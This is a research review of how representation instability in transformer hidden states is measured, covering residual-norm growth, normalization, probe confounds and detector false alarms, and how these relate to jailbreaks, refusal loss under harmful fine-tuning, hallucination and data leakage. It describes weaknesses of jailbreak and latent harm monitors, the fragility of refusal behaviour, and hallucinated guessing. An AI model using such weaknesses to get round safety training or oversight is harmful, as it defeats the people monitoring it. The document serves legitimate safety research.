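# Measuring representation instability in transformers, and which measures are tied to safety failures

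## Transformer hidden states and the safety failures in question

A large language model converts text into long lists of numbers, called vectors, transforms them in a stack of layers, and uses the result to predict what text comes next. Nearly all current models do this with a neural-network design called the transformer. Representation instability has no agreed definition, but the term broadly means that these internal numbers change too much, too suddenly or too easily. Some researchers suspect that this instability causes AI safety failures, such as a chatbot explaining how to build a weapon after its developer trained it to refuse. The main candidate measures for testing this are growth in the length of the vectors, massive activations (a few extremely large entries in those vectors), attention sinks (tokens that draw a large share of attention while carrying little meaning), sensitivity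 to small perturbations, and divergence between the paths that activations take through the model.

### One token's path through the model

Language models process text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. In the prompt "The capital of France is", for example, the last token is "is". A decoder-only transformer, the GPT-like design that *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (2024) describes, first uses a lookup table to convert this token into a vector called its embedding. The model then passes the vector through a series of layers. Llama 3.1 8B, an open model from Meta, has 32 layers and uses vectors of 4,096 numbers. The vector for one token at one layer is called a hidden state.

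Each layer updates the hidden state twice. The first update, attention, brings in information from other tokens. An attention head computes a query, a key and a value vector from each token's hidden state. To update "is", the head takes the dot product of the query for "is" with the key of each token up to and including "is". The softmax function turns these scores into positive weights that add up to 1, and the head outputs the weighted average of the values. One head might put most of its weight on "France" and another on "capital".

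The feed-forward block, a small network, then makes the second update. It expands the vector, applies a nonlinear function and shrinks the result back to the original size. The block works only on the current token, whereas attention also reads the states of all preceding tokens (*Language Models Are Capable of Metacognitive Monitoring and Control*, 2025).

Both steps work on a normalized copy of the hidden state. The LayerNorm method subtracts the mean of the vector's entries and divides by their standard deviation; RMSNorm, a common alternative, divides by the root mean square and skips the subtraction. The model then adds each step's output to the original, unnormalized state. Adapting the notation of *From Detection to Refusal* (2026), with a(l) for the state between the two steps:

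a(l) = x(l) + Attention(Norm(x(l)))

x(l+1) = a(l) + FeedForward(Norm(a(l)))

Together the two lines have the form

x(l+1) = x(l) + f(x(l))

where x(l) is the hidden state entering layer l and f is everything that the layer adds. The f is shorthand. Every layer has its own weights, and through attention f also depends on the hidden states of earlier tokens.

The final state is the embedding plus the updates from all the layers. Researchers call this running sum the residual stream. *Where Is Uncertainty Observed?* (2026) states in a formal proposition that, in a standard transformer of this type, the residual stream is the only channel through which the model's components communicate across layers and positions. A disturbance that one layer writes into the stream therefore reaches every later layer, unless a later update cancels it. The sum also tends to get longer as updates are added, and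 *Geometric Interpretation of Layer Normalization and a Comparative Analysis with RMSNorm* (2024) gives this as the reason for normalizing it. Normalization removes most of the information about length, so each block responds mainly to the vector's direction, which an update of fixed size changes less when the vector is long.

After the last layer, the model normalizes the state once more and multiplies it by the unembedding matrix to get one score, or logit, for every token in the vocabulary. Another softmax converts the logits into probabilities. If only three tokens were possible, with logits of 2, 1 and 0, their probabilities would be about 67%, 24% and 9%. The software draws a token from this distribution, such as "Paris", appends it to the text and runs all the layers again.

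### Layers, generated tokens and training steps

A representation can be unstable across layers, across generated tokens or across training steps. Farid (2026), in *Large Language Models as Nonlinear Dynamical Systems*, calls these the three clocks of a language model. The November 2026 paper summarizes about 200 studies. It draws on the mathematics of dynamical systems, which describes how a state changes step by step. The paper maps fifteen concepts from this field onto each clock and marks each match as proved, measured or conjectured.

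| Kind of time | One step | What stays fixed | What instability would look like |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layers | x(l+1) = x(l) + f(x(l)) | The weights and the input text | A small change in an early hidden state grows on its way to the output |
| Generated tokens | Draw a token and append it to the context | The weights | Two nearly identical replies drift apart, or one error leads to more |
| Training steps | θ(t+1) = θ(t) − η∇L(θ(t)) | The model's architecture | A few updates change how the model responds to the same prompt |

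In the last row, θ is the model's weights, L is the loss (the error that training reduces), ∇L is the gradient of the loss, and η is the learning rate, which sets the size of each step. Practical optimizers also rescale the gradient.

A transformer produces each token with a full pass through its layers, using fixed weights, and each training step changes the function that those passes compute. Researchers who claim instability therefore have to specify whether it occurs across layers, tokens or training steps. A jailbreak, meaning a prompt that gets a safety-trained model to answer a request it would normally refuse, works while the weights stay fixed, so any instability involved must occur across layers or tokens. When fine-tuning erodes a model's refusals, the change occurs across training steps, even if researchers look for signs of it by comparing layers before and after fine-tuning.

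Farid also says where the analogy with dynamical systems is weak. Much of the classical theory concerns long-run behavior, but a transformer has between 6 and about 100 layers, each with different weights, so concepts such as the long-run growth rate must be adapted to a fixed number of steps. During generation, the state is the whole context, which gains a token at every step and so never returns exactly to an earlier state. Training depends on a changing stream of data and often on a changing learning rate. In *Transformer Dynamics*, Fernando and Guitchounts (2025) treat the residual stream of Llama 3.1 8B as a dynamical system, but they also note that transformers lack the inherent time evolution of recurrent networks, an older design that feeds its own state back into itself.

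Theorems about simplified or untrained transformers are weak evidence about trained ones, as one of Farid's measurements shows. In simplified mathematical models of attention, the vectors of different tokens gather into clusters as depth increases. Farid checked this in GPT-2, a small OpenAI model from 2019, by scaling every token's vector to length 1 and computing the length of their average, which is 1 when all the vectors point the same way and near 0 when they are spread out. With random weights, this length rose from 0.19 to 0.80 over the model's twelve layers, as the theory implies. With trained weights, it started at 0.81 and stayed between 0.76 and 0.87.

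### The failures

Developers train chat models to refuse certain requests, usually with example replies and then with human judgments of the model's own replies. Compliance with harmful requests means the model gives help its developer trained it to withhold. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare, Prunkl and colleagues, 2026) defines jailbreaking as the use of prompts designed to bypass safeguards and produce harmful content, such as instructions for building weapons. Researchers usually report an attack success rate, which is the share of harmful prompts that get a compliant answer.

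Refusals can also disappear after further training. In the commercial setting that *SafeTuneBed* (2025) describes, a provider trains a model to refuse harmful requests, a customer uploads a training file, and the service fine-tunes the model on that file without repeating the expensive safety training. In the experiments of *RefusalGuard* (2026), fine-tuning on ten harmful examples raised the attack success rate of Gemma-2-2B, a small Google model, above 70% on three safety benchmarks and lowered its refusal rate below 30%. Qwen-14B, a larger model from Alibaba, deteriorated in much the same way. Fine-tuning on harmless examples can also weaken safety, as in earlier work recounted by *Safety Offset Learning* (2026), where researchers selected examples that resembled harmful ones in the model's representations or gradients.

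A hallucination is a plausible falsehood that a model presents as fact. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked the open model DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave three different dates, all wrong. Kalai and colleagues call such falsehoods extrinsic hallucinations because they contradict the training data or the outside world. An intrinsic hallucination contradicts the prompt. For example, in ten trials the same model counted two or three Ds in "DEEPSEEK", which has one.

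A model leaks training data when it reproduces text from its training set for a user. Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues (2026), in *Extractable Memorization From First Principles*, distinguish memorization, where the model assigns unusually high probability to a particular training sequence, from extraction, where a prompt gets the model to output that sequence. A matching output alone proves neither, since a capable model can complete predictable text it never trained on, so they run the same test on comparable text from outside the training set. On Wikipedia passages, the open model OLMo 2 32B reproduced ten-token endings of unseen passages about 24% as often as endings of passages it had trained on, so roughly a quarter of the apparent leaks at that length were false positives. *Privacy Is Not Just Memorization!* (2025) argues that researchers have overstated the privacy threat from word-for-word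 reproduction of pretraining data, especially for text that appeared fewer than four times.

Whether all of these count as safety failures depends on the definition. Bengio and colleagues define safety as being unlikely to cause harm, whether through misuse or malfunction, and every failure above can qualify on that definition. They define reliability as consistently performing the intended function, and they list hallucination as a reliability problem. A stricter usage reserves "safety failure" for the breakdown of a protection against harm. In this sense, harmful compliance and the loss of refusals are safety failures, while hallucination is a reliability failure, even though a wrong dose in a medical answer could injure someone. Leakage is a privacy failure, which becomes a safety failure when the text is personal or confidential, but not when it is a famous quotation. The distinction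 matters when weighing evidence, because a measure that predicts wrong answers about birthdays may have no bearing on jailbreaks.

### Instability or training as the cause

On the instability account, a failure begins when hidden states leave the region or path that supports normal behaviour, which then leads to the bad output. *ARREST* (2026) traces both safety failures and factual hallucinations to deviations in internal representations, and reports that correcting these deviations with an external regulator reduces both. It measures deviation as the difference between the activations of a base model and those of an aligned reference model. *Probing the Robustness of Large Language Models Safety to Latent Perturbations* (2025) describes a narrower weakness, in which safety training changes a model's outputs but leaves it vulnerable to subtle changes in its intermediate activations. *Guardians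 and Offenders* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) surveys studies that may explain this weakness. Some find that a single direction in activation space controls much of a model's refusal behaviour, and others that removing a sparse set of weights weakens safety while preserving most other abilities. If refusals depend on so small a part of the model, a well-chosen prompt or ten training examples might be enough to disrupt them. If the instability account is right, several dissimilar failures have a common cause, which a monitor might detect before the model produces any text.

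The contrary view is that a model fails because of what its developers trained it to do. Kalai and colleagues support this view with a proof about hallucination. Any language model can be used to classify statements as valid or invalid, by accepting those to which it gives more than a threshold probability. They show that, apart from correction terms that are small in typical cases, the model's rate of generating errors is at least twice this classifier's error rate on an even mix of valid and invalid statements. No classifier can reliably judge facts without a pattern, such as birthdays, unless it has seen them before. If 20% of the birthdays in the training data appear exactly once, a base model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. Later training preserves the guessing because most benchmarks award a point for a correct answer and nothing for "I don't know", so guessing can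 only raise the score. The proof does not depend on the transformer architecture or on hidden states. Training could also explain the other failures. Fine-tuning on harmful examples directly teaches a model to comply with harmful requests, memorized text is a training target that the model has matched too closely, and a jailbreak may succeed because safety training never covered prompts like it. Human feedback can also push a model towards error. *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026) cites evidence that human raters prefer answers that agree with them.

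Both views could be right about the same failure. Training sets the weights, which produce the hidden states, so a failure that training causes will also leave an internal trace, and finding one does not favour either view. The views differ on whether reducing the instability itself, without teaching the model new behaviour, would reduce the failures. Hidden states are also only loosely linked to behaviour. *DANGERLENS* (2026) compares models that received the same final safety training, one of them after exposure to harmful examples, and finds that models can refuse similarly while differing in their internal access to hazardous concepts. Conversely, *Trained on Harm, Still Refusing* (2026) cites work suggesting that safety-related information can remain in a model's representations while the model gives a harmful answer. The fault would then lie in the step from detecting harm to refusing,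 and a measure of how well the hidden states register harm would miss it.

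## What a measure of instability has to specify and show

To test whether instability causes failures, researchers need to measure it as a number that they can compare between cases that fail and cases that do not. To define that number, they must choose which state to measure, what change or comparison to make, how to measure distance, how to normalize the result, and what baseline counts as ordinary change. Two teams that choose differently can reach opposite conclusions about the same model.

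### Five choices

The state might be a single hidden state, an average over all tokens, or a summary of every layer. In *Faithful Latent Harm Monitors Work No Better Than the Model's Own Behaviour*, Mishra, Chatterjee and Maniyar (2026) found that results can also depend heavily on which token the state is taken from. They tested Latent Guard, a monitor that scores a prompt by whether its hidden states are closer in direction to those of an average harmful prompt or an average harmless one. In 15 models, they set the threshold so that the monitor flagged as many harmless prompts as the model itself refused. At the last token of the user's request, the monitor typically caught 23% of harmful prompts, fewer than the 32% that the models refused. At the last token before the reply, it caught 44%, largely because the hidden state there already reflects the model's decision to refuse.

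A measure of instability has to specify which representations it compares and how it calculates the distance between them. The representations could come from two prompts, two layers, two runs, or one model before and after fine-tuning. Euclidean distance is the straight-line distance between two vectors, while cosine distance depends only on the angle between them. If a hidden state grows in length from 100 to 200 and keeps its direction, the Euclidean distance between the old and new states is 100 and the cosine distance is 0. A few outlier entries can dominate either measure.

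Normalization sets the scale against which a shift is measured. A shift of 10 is 10% of a vector of length 100 but only 1% of a vector of length 1,000, so raw distances can grow across a model's layers simply because the vectors get longer.

Finally, the result needs a baseline. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) examines scores of how similarly two networks represent the same inputs. For some common scores, the value expected from unrelated networks is well above zero and grows roughly with d/n, where d is the width of the vectors and n is the number of inputs. Wider models therefore look more alike by chance. Reporting the best match among many layers inflates the score further, since two 32-layer models offer 1,024 pairs to choose from. The remedy is to shuffle which input goes with which vector in one network many times, recompute the score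 after each shuffle, and count only what exceeds the shuffled scores. After this correction, most of the growing similarity that earlier work had reported between large networks disappeared from measures of overall structure, but agreement about which inputs are close neighbours remained.

A natural baseline for instability is how much a harmless difference, such as a rewording that keeps the meaning, changes the representation. Without it, readers can't tell whether a large shift on jailbreak prompts is any larger than the shift between any two different prompts.

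### Three meanings of stability

In *Representational Stability of Truth in Large Language Models*, Dies, Maynard and colleagues (2025) test how a classifier changes when the definition of truth changes. They train a probe, a small classifier that reads a property off hidden states, to separate true statements from all others. They then relabel some statements that are neither true nor false, such as "The city of Norminsk is located in Jamoates", as true, and retrain the probe. The representation counts as stable if the boundary between true and not true barely moves. The language model's weights and its hidden states for each statement stay the same throughout, so instability in this sense is a change in the probe's boundary and doesn't require any change in the hidden states.

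A revised version of the paper, *Epistemic Familiarity is Associated With Belief Stability in Large Language Models*, covers 21 models and adds a test of their answers. The retrained probes rejected fewer than 8% of the true statements that the original probes had accepted. When the researchers put 100 invented statements in the prompt and asked about true ones, the models' answers changed far more. For city locations, the median model stopped endorsing about half of the true statements it had accepted before, compared with 27% or less when the added statements came from well-known fiction. In both tests, unfamiliar statements generally disrupted judgments at least as much as familiar ones. The sizes of the effects in the two tests are not directly comparable, because retraining a probe and adding text to a prompt are different interventions.

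In *The Geometric Canary*, Raju (2026) defines stability as consistency in the distances between inputs. The method randomly splits the entries of each vector into two halves and calculates the cosine distance between every pair of inputs within each half. It then ranks the pairs by distance and measures how closely the rankings from the two halves correlate. Raju measures drift as 1 minus the correlation between the rankings from a base model and its instruction-tuned version. For the same Llama models before and after the same training, drift averaged 34.0% on this measure but 6.5% on centered kernel alignment, a standard similarity score that gives most weight to the largest directions of variation.

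A proposal from February 2026 uses "instability" to mean a loss of coherence across the turns of a conversation. A model might contradict itself, drop its earlier assumptions or become more sensitive to phrasing. The hypothesis is that instability appears while the answers still look fine, so monitoring it could give early warning. The proposal includes no experiment, but it lists results that would count against the hypothesis, such as failures that occur without detectable instability.

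| Choice | Shifting the definition of truth | Comparing pairwise distances | Coherence across turns |
|---|---|---|---|
| State | Hidden states at one selected layer | Final-layer states, averaged over tokens | Not specified |
| Comparison | Probes trained with different labels | A model before and after instruction tuning | Similar prompts or successive turns |
| Distance | Number of true statements that the new probe rejects | 1 minus the rank correlation of the distances | Not specified |
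| Normalization | Divide by the number the old probe accepted | Scale each vector to length 1 | Not specified |
| Baseline | Random vectors labelled as true | Changes that barely affect accuracy | Not specified |

Stability can also refer to outputs alone. *Benchmarking AI risk behaviors* (2026) separates sampling stability (agreement between repeated runs of one prompt) from perturbation stability (agreement between versions of a prompt that differ in irrelevant details). A model that always picks its most probable token would score almost perfectly on sampling stability but could still have poor perturbation stability. A result about one kind of stability therefore does not establish another, even within a single paper. Raju's label-free measure detects drift, but on a standard sentiment dataset its correlation with how easily researchers could steer a model by adding a vector to its representations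 was only about 0.10, compared with 0.96 for a version that used the sentiment labels.

### Four grades of evidence

Evidence is descriptive when researchers observe a quantity in models without comparing failures with normal cases. Raju's drift figures are descriptive with respect to safety because they show that instruction tuning reorganizes representations, but not whether the reorganized models are easier to jailbreak.

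A quantity is associated with a failure when it differs between failing and non-failing cases in one dataset. Such a difference can easily arise by chance, because there are thousands of entries per vector and dozens of layers to search. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) warns against relabelling a difference between groups as an "instability" parameter, and recommends choosing the comparison before inspecting the failures.

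Predictive evidence must also show that the quantity forecasts failures on new kinds of data and that it adds predictive power to a simpler baseline. Fomin (2026), in *When Benchmarks Lie*, tested the first condition by training probes for malicious prompts on all but one of a group of datasets and testing them on the one left out. AUROC, the usual summary of such tests, is the chance that a detector scores a random positive case above a random negative one, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. In Llama 3.1 8B, AUROC fell from 0.996 when training and test prompts came from the same datasets to 0.912 when they came from different ones. A separate classifier could identify a prompt's dataset from the model's internal features with 96.6% accuracy. Several datasets contained only malicious or only harmless prompts, so recognizing the dataset was often enough to classify a prompt correctly.

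Mishra and colleagues tested the second condition with reworded prompts. A classifier that only weighs words and word pairs reached an AUROC of 0.75, while Latent Guard, trained on the same examples, reached 0.65. A linear probe on hidden states reached 0.81, as did a classifier using sentence embeddings, which are vectors from a separate, small text model. The probe was clearly better on one type of prompt, harmful requests wrapped in a persuasive argument. For the other types, the evidence suggests that using the large model's hidden states added little to using the text alone.

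Interventional evidence comes from changing the quantity and finding that the failure rate changes while the model's general ability stays intact. *LLM Alignment–Utility Asymmetry under Semantic-Preserving Transformations* (2026) describes such an experiment on Llama 3 8B. The researchers created harmful and harmless requests, each in a plain and a transformed version. A probe trained on the plain requests separated harmful from harmless ones almost perfectly in the middle layers, but reached an AUROC of only about 0.80 on the transformed requests. The researchers then copied hidden states from the plain harmful requests into the model as it processed the transformed ones, and concluded from the effect on its replies that the weaker internal signal contributes to the safety failure.

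The condition about general ability matters because a model that can no longer write a coherent sentence will also stop giving instructions for building weapons. Interventions also need a control of similar size. In Raju's steering experiments on artificial sentences, pushing representations along a direction learned from the task reduced accuracy 10.8 times as much as pushing them in random directions. On a harder task, judging whether one sentence follows from another, it reduced accuracy only 1.3 times as much. Without the random directions for comparison, most of the effect on the harder task would have looked specific to the learned direction.

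### Confounds

A measure can have a real association with safety failures for reasons unrelated to instability. Five confounds are common enough to check in every study: prompt length, topic, token position, unusual wording and general damage to the model.

Many jailbreaks are long role-playing scenarios, while the harmless prompts in a comparison are often single questions. Almost any quantity will usually reach a higher maximum over 1,000 tokens than over 10, even if its distribution is the same at every token. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) found that probes trained on short prompts did not transfer well to long ones, and that one popular design raised too many false alarms on long inputs.

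Reply length causes a similar problem in work on hallucination. In *HalluCXR* (2026), a study of models that interpret chest X-rays, response length alone predicted hallucination with an AUROC of 0.843, and adding the model's confidence and two other features raised this only to 0.858. Hidden states can also contain information about length before the reply is written, since *How Much is Left?* (2026) reports that a linear probe can use them to estimate how many tokens a model has yet to write. One check is to compare only cases of similar length. *Actionable Hallucination Detection* (2026) splits outputs into four length groups and finds an AUROC of at least 0.955 in each, so length is unlikely to explain that detector's success.

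Topic is a confound when harmful prompts mention bombs and harmless ones mention recipes. Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *False Sense of Security*, trained probes that were over 98% accurate on prompts from familiar datasets, but simple word-counting classifiers did nearly as well. The researchers then replaced the harmful content but kept the sentence structure, turning "How to make a bomb" into "How to make a bread". The probes still labelled most of these harmless requests as malicious, with accuracy of 8–37%, which rose to 83–100% when the researchers paraphrased the requests. The probes also wrongly flagged 40–80% of harmless questions containing alarming words, such as how to kill a Python process. Harmful and harmless prompts with the same topic and phrasing are a much better test.

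Prompts can also be unusual without being harmful. The dedicated jailbreak detectors in *BELLS-O* (2026) each flagged more than 25% of harmless requests written in the style of a jailbreak, and one, Lakera Guard, flagged 81.9%. *Beyond AUROC* (Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues, 2026) included a detector based only on perplexity, a measure of how badly a language model predicts a text. With a target of 1% false alarms, the detector caught every prompt from one family of attacks with strange suffixes on three of four models. Averaged over twelve attack families, it caught only 9–17%. An instability measure that succeeds mainly on strange suffixes may therefore be detecting strangeness, which perplexity can detect with less computation.

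Token position becomes a confound when researchers read failing and normal cases at different points, or when the text just before that point differs. Using the same layer of Llama 3.1 8B, Fomin detected 65% of the prompts in one harmful dataset from the last token before the reply and 43% from the last token of the user's message. On another dataset, the last token before the reply did worse, with 29% against 71%. David and Fomin (2026), in *Prompted to Discriminate*, found that adding an irrelevant sentence about the ocean after the prompt raised the average AUROC of probes on Gemma by 1.3 percentage points. They therefore compare a new instruction both with a neutral one and with no added text.

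General damage is the hardest of the five to rule out in fine-tuning studies. Raju added random noise at 51 strengths to the representations of 26 sentence-embedding models and measured how much accuracy they lost on sentiment classification. Three measures of drift each had a correlation of about 0.93 with the lost accuracy. If the damage is large enough, nearly any measure of internal change will track failures, including those unrelated to safety. A study of harmful fine-tuning should therefore include a model that changed by a similar amount during harmless fine-tuning.

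### Rare failures and false alarms

A measure can pass all these checks and still raise mostly false alarms, because most prompts are harmless. Suppose that 100 of 10,000 prompts are harmful, and that a detector catches 90% of them with a false-alarm rate of 5%. It flags 90 harmful prompts and 495 harmless ones, so only about 15% of its flags are correct. *Evaluating Deception, Not Just Deepfakes* (2026) gives an example in which one interaction in 1,000 is an attack. With 90% detection and a false-alarm rate of 1%, only 8.3% of the flags are correct.

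These shares depend on how common the failure is, but AUROC does not, so a detector with a high AUROC can still raise many more false alarms than true ones. *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* (2026) reports a detector with an AUROC of 0.879 that produced 12.2 false alerts for every true one when 2% of cases were attacks. That rate might be acceptable if each flag triggered a second check that took little compute, but it would be unacceptable if each flag blocked a user. Kramár and colleagues use a second check of this kind, passing only uncertain cases from a probe to a full language model.

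A detector's false-alarm rate may be higher in real use than in testing. Tehabsim and colleagues tested MTK, a detector that tracks how a prompt's hidden states rank against known harmful and harmless examples from layer to layer. They set its threshold for 5% false alarms on a curated set of harmless instructions. On prompts from real users, the rate was between 12% and 27%, depending on the model. At 27%, the detector in the worked example would raise 2,763 flags, and about 3% of them would be correct.

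Resetting the threshold on real users' prompts brought false alarms back to about 5%, but some attacks then went undetected. On Llama 3 8B, MTK caught only 0.2% of the prompts in one attack family, despite an AUROC of 0.918 for that family. AUROC can be high in such a case because it averages over every threshold, including those that flag too many harmless prompts to be usable, and these attacks scored just below the usable thresholds. When Tehabsim and colleagues allowed only 1% false alarms, none of the four detectors that read a model's internal signals caught more than 42% of attacks on average, although average AUROC was as high as 0.962.

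## Growth of the residual norm

The residual norm is the length of a hidden state at a given layer, computed as the square root of the sum of its squared entries. It is the simplest candidate measure of instability because it needs only one number per token per layer and no second run for comparison. In most working language models it rises steeply with depth, so a large norm alone does not indicate a problem.

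### Why the norm grows

Most current models are "pre-norm", meaning they normalize the input to each block but not the running sum in the residual stream, so nothing resets the sum's length between layers. Post-norm models, such as the original 2017 transformer, normalize the sum directly, which keeps its length roughly constant.

*Learning in Compact Spaces with Approximately Normalized Transformer* (2025) gives a short derivation that explains why updates of a fixed length have less effect as the residual norm grows. Suppose that every update has length 1 and is independent of the others. Independent vectors with thousands of entries are almost perpendicular, so their squared lengths add up, and the sum of n updates has a length of about √n. After 100 updates, the sum has a length of about 10. Another update of length 1 would turn it by less than 6 degrees, and an update would need a length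 of about 10 to match the length of the sum.

A model can keep its later layers influential by learning to produce larger updates in them, but this makes the norm grow even faster. Csordás, Manning and Potts (2025), in *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?*, point out that weight decay, a common training penalty on large weights, discourages these larger updates. Normalization layers usually include a learned gain that multiplies their output, and developers often exempt these gains from weight decay, so the gains may allow larger updates despite the penalty. *Learning in Compact Spaces* identifies the gains as the likely source of the larger updates.

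### Measurements in trained models

*Residual stream norms grow exponentially over the forward pass*, a forum post by Heimersheim and Turner (2023), measured the residual norm in GPT-2 XL, a 48-layer OpenAI model, on dozens of prompts. The norm grew by an average of about 4.5% per layer, which would multiply it by about 8 over 48 layers. The exponential pattern was clearest between layers 5 and 41, where this rate implies a factor of 4.9. Equal-sized independent updates cannot account for the measurements, because they would make the norm grow in proportion to the square root of depth, a factor of only 2.9 over the same layers. To produce 4.5% growth, an update that points along the hidden state must be 4.5% as long as the hidden state, while a perpendicular update must be about 30% as long.

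Heimersheim and Turner then looked in the weights for the source of the growth. The matrices that produce the attention heads' outputs grew with depth at about the same rate as the outputs. When they fed random normalized vectors into the feed-forward blocks, the outputs also grew at that rate between layers 30 and 43. Much of the growth therefore seems to be learned. They favour the explanation that normalization makes old information hard to delete. To cancel a vector v, a block has to add −v, but its normalized input does not contain v's length in the residual stream. Adding new information at a slightly larger scale is easier. They say they do not fully understand the mechanism.

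In some EleutherAI models, including members of the Pythia family, the norm fell in later layers instead of growing. The first token's norm also changes differently from other tokens' norms in many models, and the same can be true of padding tokens. In GPT-2 XL, the first token's norm rose much faster than the others, levelled off and then declined, so Heimersheim and Turner left that token out of their averages.

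The residual norm also grows in newer models, but in different patterns. Fernando and Guitchounts recorded the last token's hidden state in Llama 3.1 8B for 1,000 Wikipedia passages and found that most entries grew larger through the layers. Csordás and colleagues tested the 70-billion-parameter version on ten maths problems and found that the norm grew rapidly. The blocks' outputs grew more slowly than the residual stream. The size of each layer's update relative to the residual norm was fairly steady in the first half of the model, fell sharply around the middle and rose again only in the last few layers.

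*The Tell-Tale Norm* (Zhang, Ding and colleagues, 2026) reports that in Alibaba's Qwen3 models the norm stays low and stable through most of the layers, then rises sharply in roughly the last quarter. A monitor calibrated on GPT-2's smooth curve might flag this normal rise as an anomaly, so a norm has to be compared with a baseline from the same model, layer and token position.

### How a large norm damps small changes

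The effect of the norm on sensitivity follows from the formula for RMSNorm. The root mean square of a vector x with d entries equals ||x||/√d, where ||x|| is the norm. Leaving out the learned gain and a tiny constant that prevents division by zero, this gives

RMSNorm(x) = √d · x / ||x||

Now add a small vector δ to x. To first order, the norm changes by xᵀδ/||x||, where xᵀδ is the dot product of x and δ. The quotient rule gives

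change in x/||x|| ≈ δ/||x|| − x(xᵀδ)/||x||³

Multiplying by √d and factoring out δ leaves the Jacobian, the matrix of derivatives that converts a small input change into an output change:

J = (√d / ||x||) (I − xxᵀ/||x||²)

Here I is the identity matrix. The second bracket removes the part of δ that points along x, since changing x's length does not change its direction. The first bracket scales the rest by a factor that shrinks as the norm of x grows. In Llama 3.1 8B, d is 4,096, so √d is 64. A change of length 1 perpendicular to x therefore produces an output change of length 1 when the norm of x is 64, but only 0.1 when the norm is 640.

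Norm growth can thus make a model less sensitive to a perturbation of fixed size. The residual connection carries the perturbation forward, but later blocks respond to it less, and the normalization before the output divides it by a larger number. If a perturbation entered GPT-2 XL at the first layer and later layers only carried it forward, it would end up about eight times smaller relative to the hidden state. On this reasoning, a large norm is a sign of robustness rather than fragility.

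Later blocks can still outweigh the damping. *Chaos in reason* (Jaca, Török and Benedek, 2026) analyzed each component's Jacobian and found that attention and feed-forward blocks expand perturbations, while normalization and residual connections counteract the expansion. The damping also applies only to perturbations of fixed size. A jailbreak changes the prompt, and the resulting differences in later updates can grow as the updates do.

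### The curse of depth

The same Jacobian affects training because gradients pass backwards through each normalization step. Doubling the length of x leaves the next block's input unchanged but halves the gradient passed back through the normalization. *The Life Cycle of a Massive Activation* (2026) therefore describes residual magnitude as having almost no effect on the forward pass but a significant effect on the backward pass.

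Sun, Song and colleagues (2025), in *The Curse of Depth in Large Language Models*, argue that this effect leaves many later layers underused. They work with σ, the standard deviation of a hidden state's entries, which equals ||x||/√d when the entries average zero. The factor √d/||x|| in the Jacobian is then 1/σ. Assuming independent, normally distributed states and weights, they show that the variance σ² grows at least linearly and at most exponentially with depth. They also bound the effect of a change in the first layer's input x₁ on the final output y_L of a model with L layers:

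||∂y_L/∂x₁|| ≤ ∏(1 + A/σ_ℓ + B/σ_ℓ²)

The product runs over the layers ℓ, and A and B are constants. If the variance grows exponentially, the extra terms shrink so fast that the product stays below a fixed limit however many layers the model has. Very deep layers then pass their input on almost unchanged. Jacobians from the trained model Llama 2 7B showed this pattern in the deeper layers. In several pre-norm models, removing any one of many deep layers barely reduced accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. In BERT-Large, an older post-norm model, removing deep layers did more damage than removing early ones.

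Sun and colleagues propose LayerNorm Scaling, which multiplies the normalized input to layer ℓ by 1/√ℓ, so the input to layer 16 is a quarter of its usual size. In a model with 130 million parameters, this cut the final layer's variance from about 175 to about 25, which corresponds to a norm about 2.6 times smaller. In a model with 7 billion parameters, trained on 20 billion tokens, the scaling lowered the loss from 2.69 to 2.50. In their tests at 1 billion parameters, the post-norm model failed to train, with a perplexity of about 1,391, compared with 17.0 for the pre-norm model and 15.7 for the rescaled one.

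Later work supports the link between depth and variance but casts doubt on LayerNorm Scaling as a remedy. In controlled experiments, *When Does Sparsity Mitigate the Curse of Depth in LLMs* (2026) found that last-layer variance rose with depth in models of the same width. *Do Depth-Grown Models Overcome the Curse of Depth?* (2025) reports that LayerNorm Scaling concentrated computation in earlier layers and did not improve the use of later ones. In *LayerRoPE* (2026), models with LayerNorm Scaling got worse beyond 96 layers, whereas ordinary pre-norm models improved up to 256 layers and got worse at 512. Flattening the norm profile can also coincide with worse performance. *SiameseNorm* (2026) raised the starting norm from about 2 to about 45, which flattened the profile in the early layers but worsened perplexity by 0.4.

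A small relative update can also have a large effect on the model's output. Csordás and colleagues skipped one layer at a time in Llama 3.1 70B. Skipping a layer in the second half barely altered what subsequent layers added, but it changed the output probabilities about as much as skipping an earlier layer did. They concluded that the later layers mostly refine the current prediction. The MMLU tests may have missed such refinements, because a multiple-choice answer changes only when another option becomes more probable.

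These experiments change how a model trains, so researchers could use them to test whether norm growth affects safety. Researchers could give a rescaled model and an ordinary one the same safety training and compare their refusals. The two models would need similar general ability, since a better language model might refuse differently for reasons unrelated to its norms.

### Absolute and relative distance

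When the norm grows, absolute and relative measures of change can show opposite trends for the same hidden states. Suppose a state has a norm of 50 at an early layer and the next update moves it by 10. At a late layer, its norm is 400 and the update moves it by 20. The absolute change has doubled, while the relative change has fallen from 20% to 5%.

Fernando and Guitchounts found this kind of disagreement in Llama 3.1 8B. The Euclidean distance between successive states increased with depth, most steeply in the last third of the model, which they describe as acceleration. The cosine similarity between successive states also increased, so the state was turning less at each step. Someone who measured only angles could have concluded that the representation was settling down.

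Later blocks receive a normalized state, so angles and relative distances usually measure changes in their input better than absolute distance does. Absolute distance is still useful for some purposes, such as checking whether a fixed-length steering vector is large enough to have an effect at a particular layer. Estimates of how fast perturbations grow across layers also need to correct for the growing norm.

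Normalization can even reverse a comparison between models. Gahtan, Galil and Bronstein (2026), in *The Residual Stream's Effective Depth*, summarize how much hidden states differ across a model's L layers:

D = L / (1 + 2 Σ(1 − k/L) ρ(k))

ρ(k) is the average similarity of layers k apart, measured by centered kernel alignment, and the sum runs from k = 1 to L − 1. D ranges from 1, when all the layers have identical states, to L, when their states are unrelated. Hidden states overlap because each one contains the sum of earlier updates. Even if the updates were all unrelated, D would be only 2L/(L+1), just under 2.

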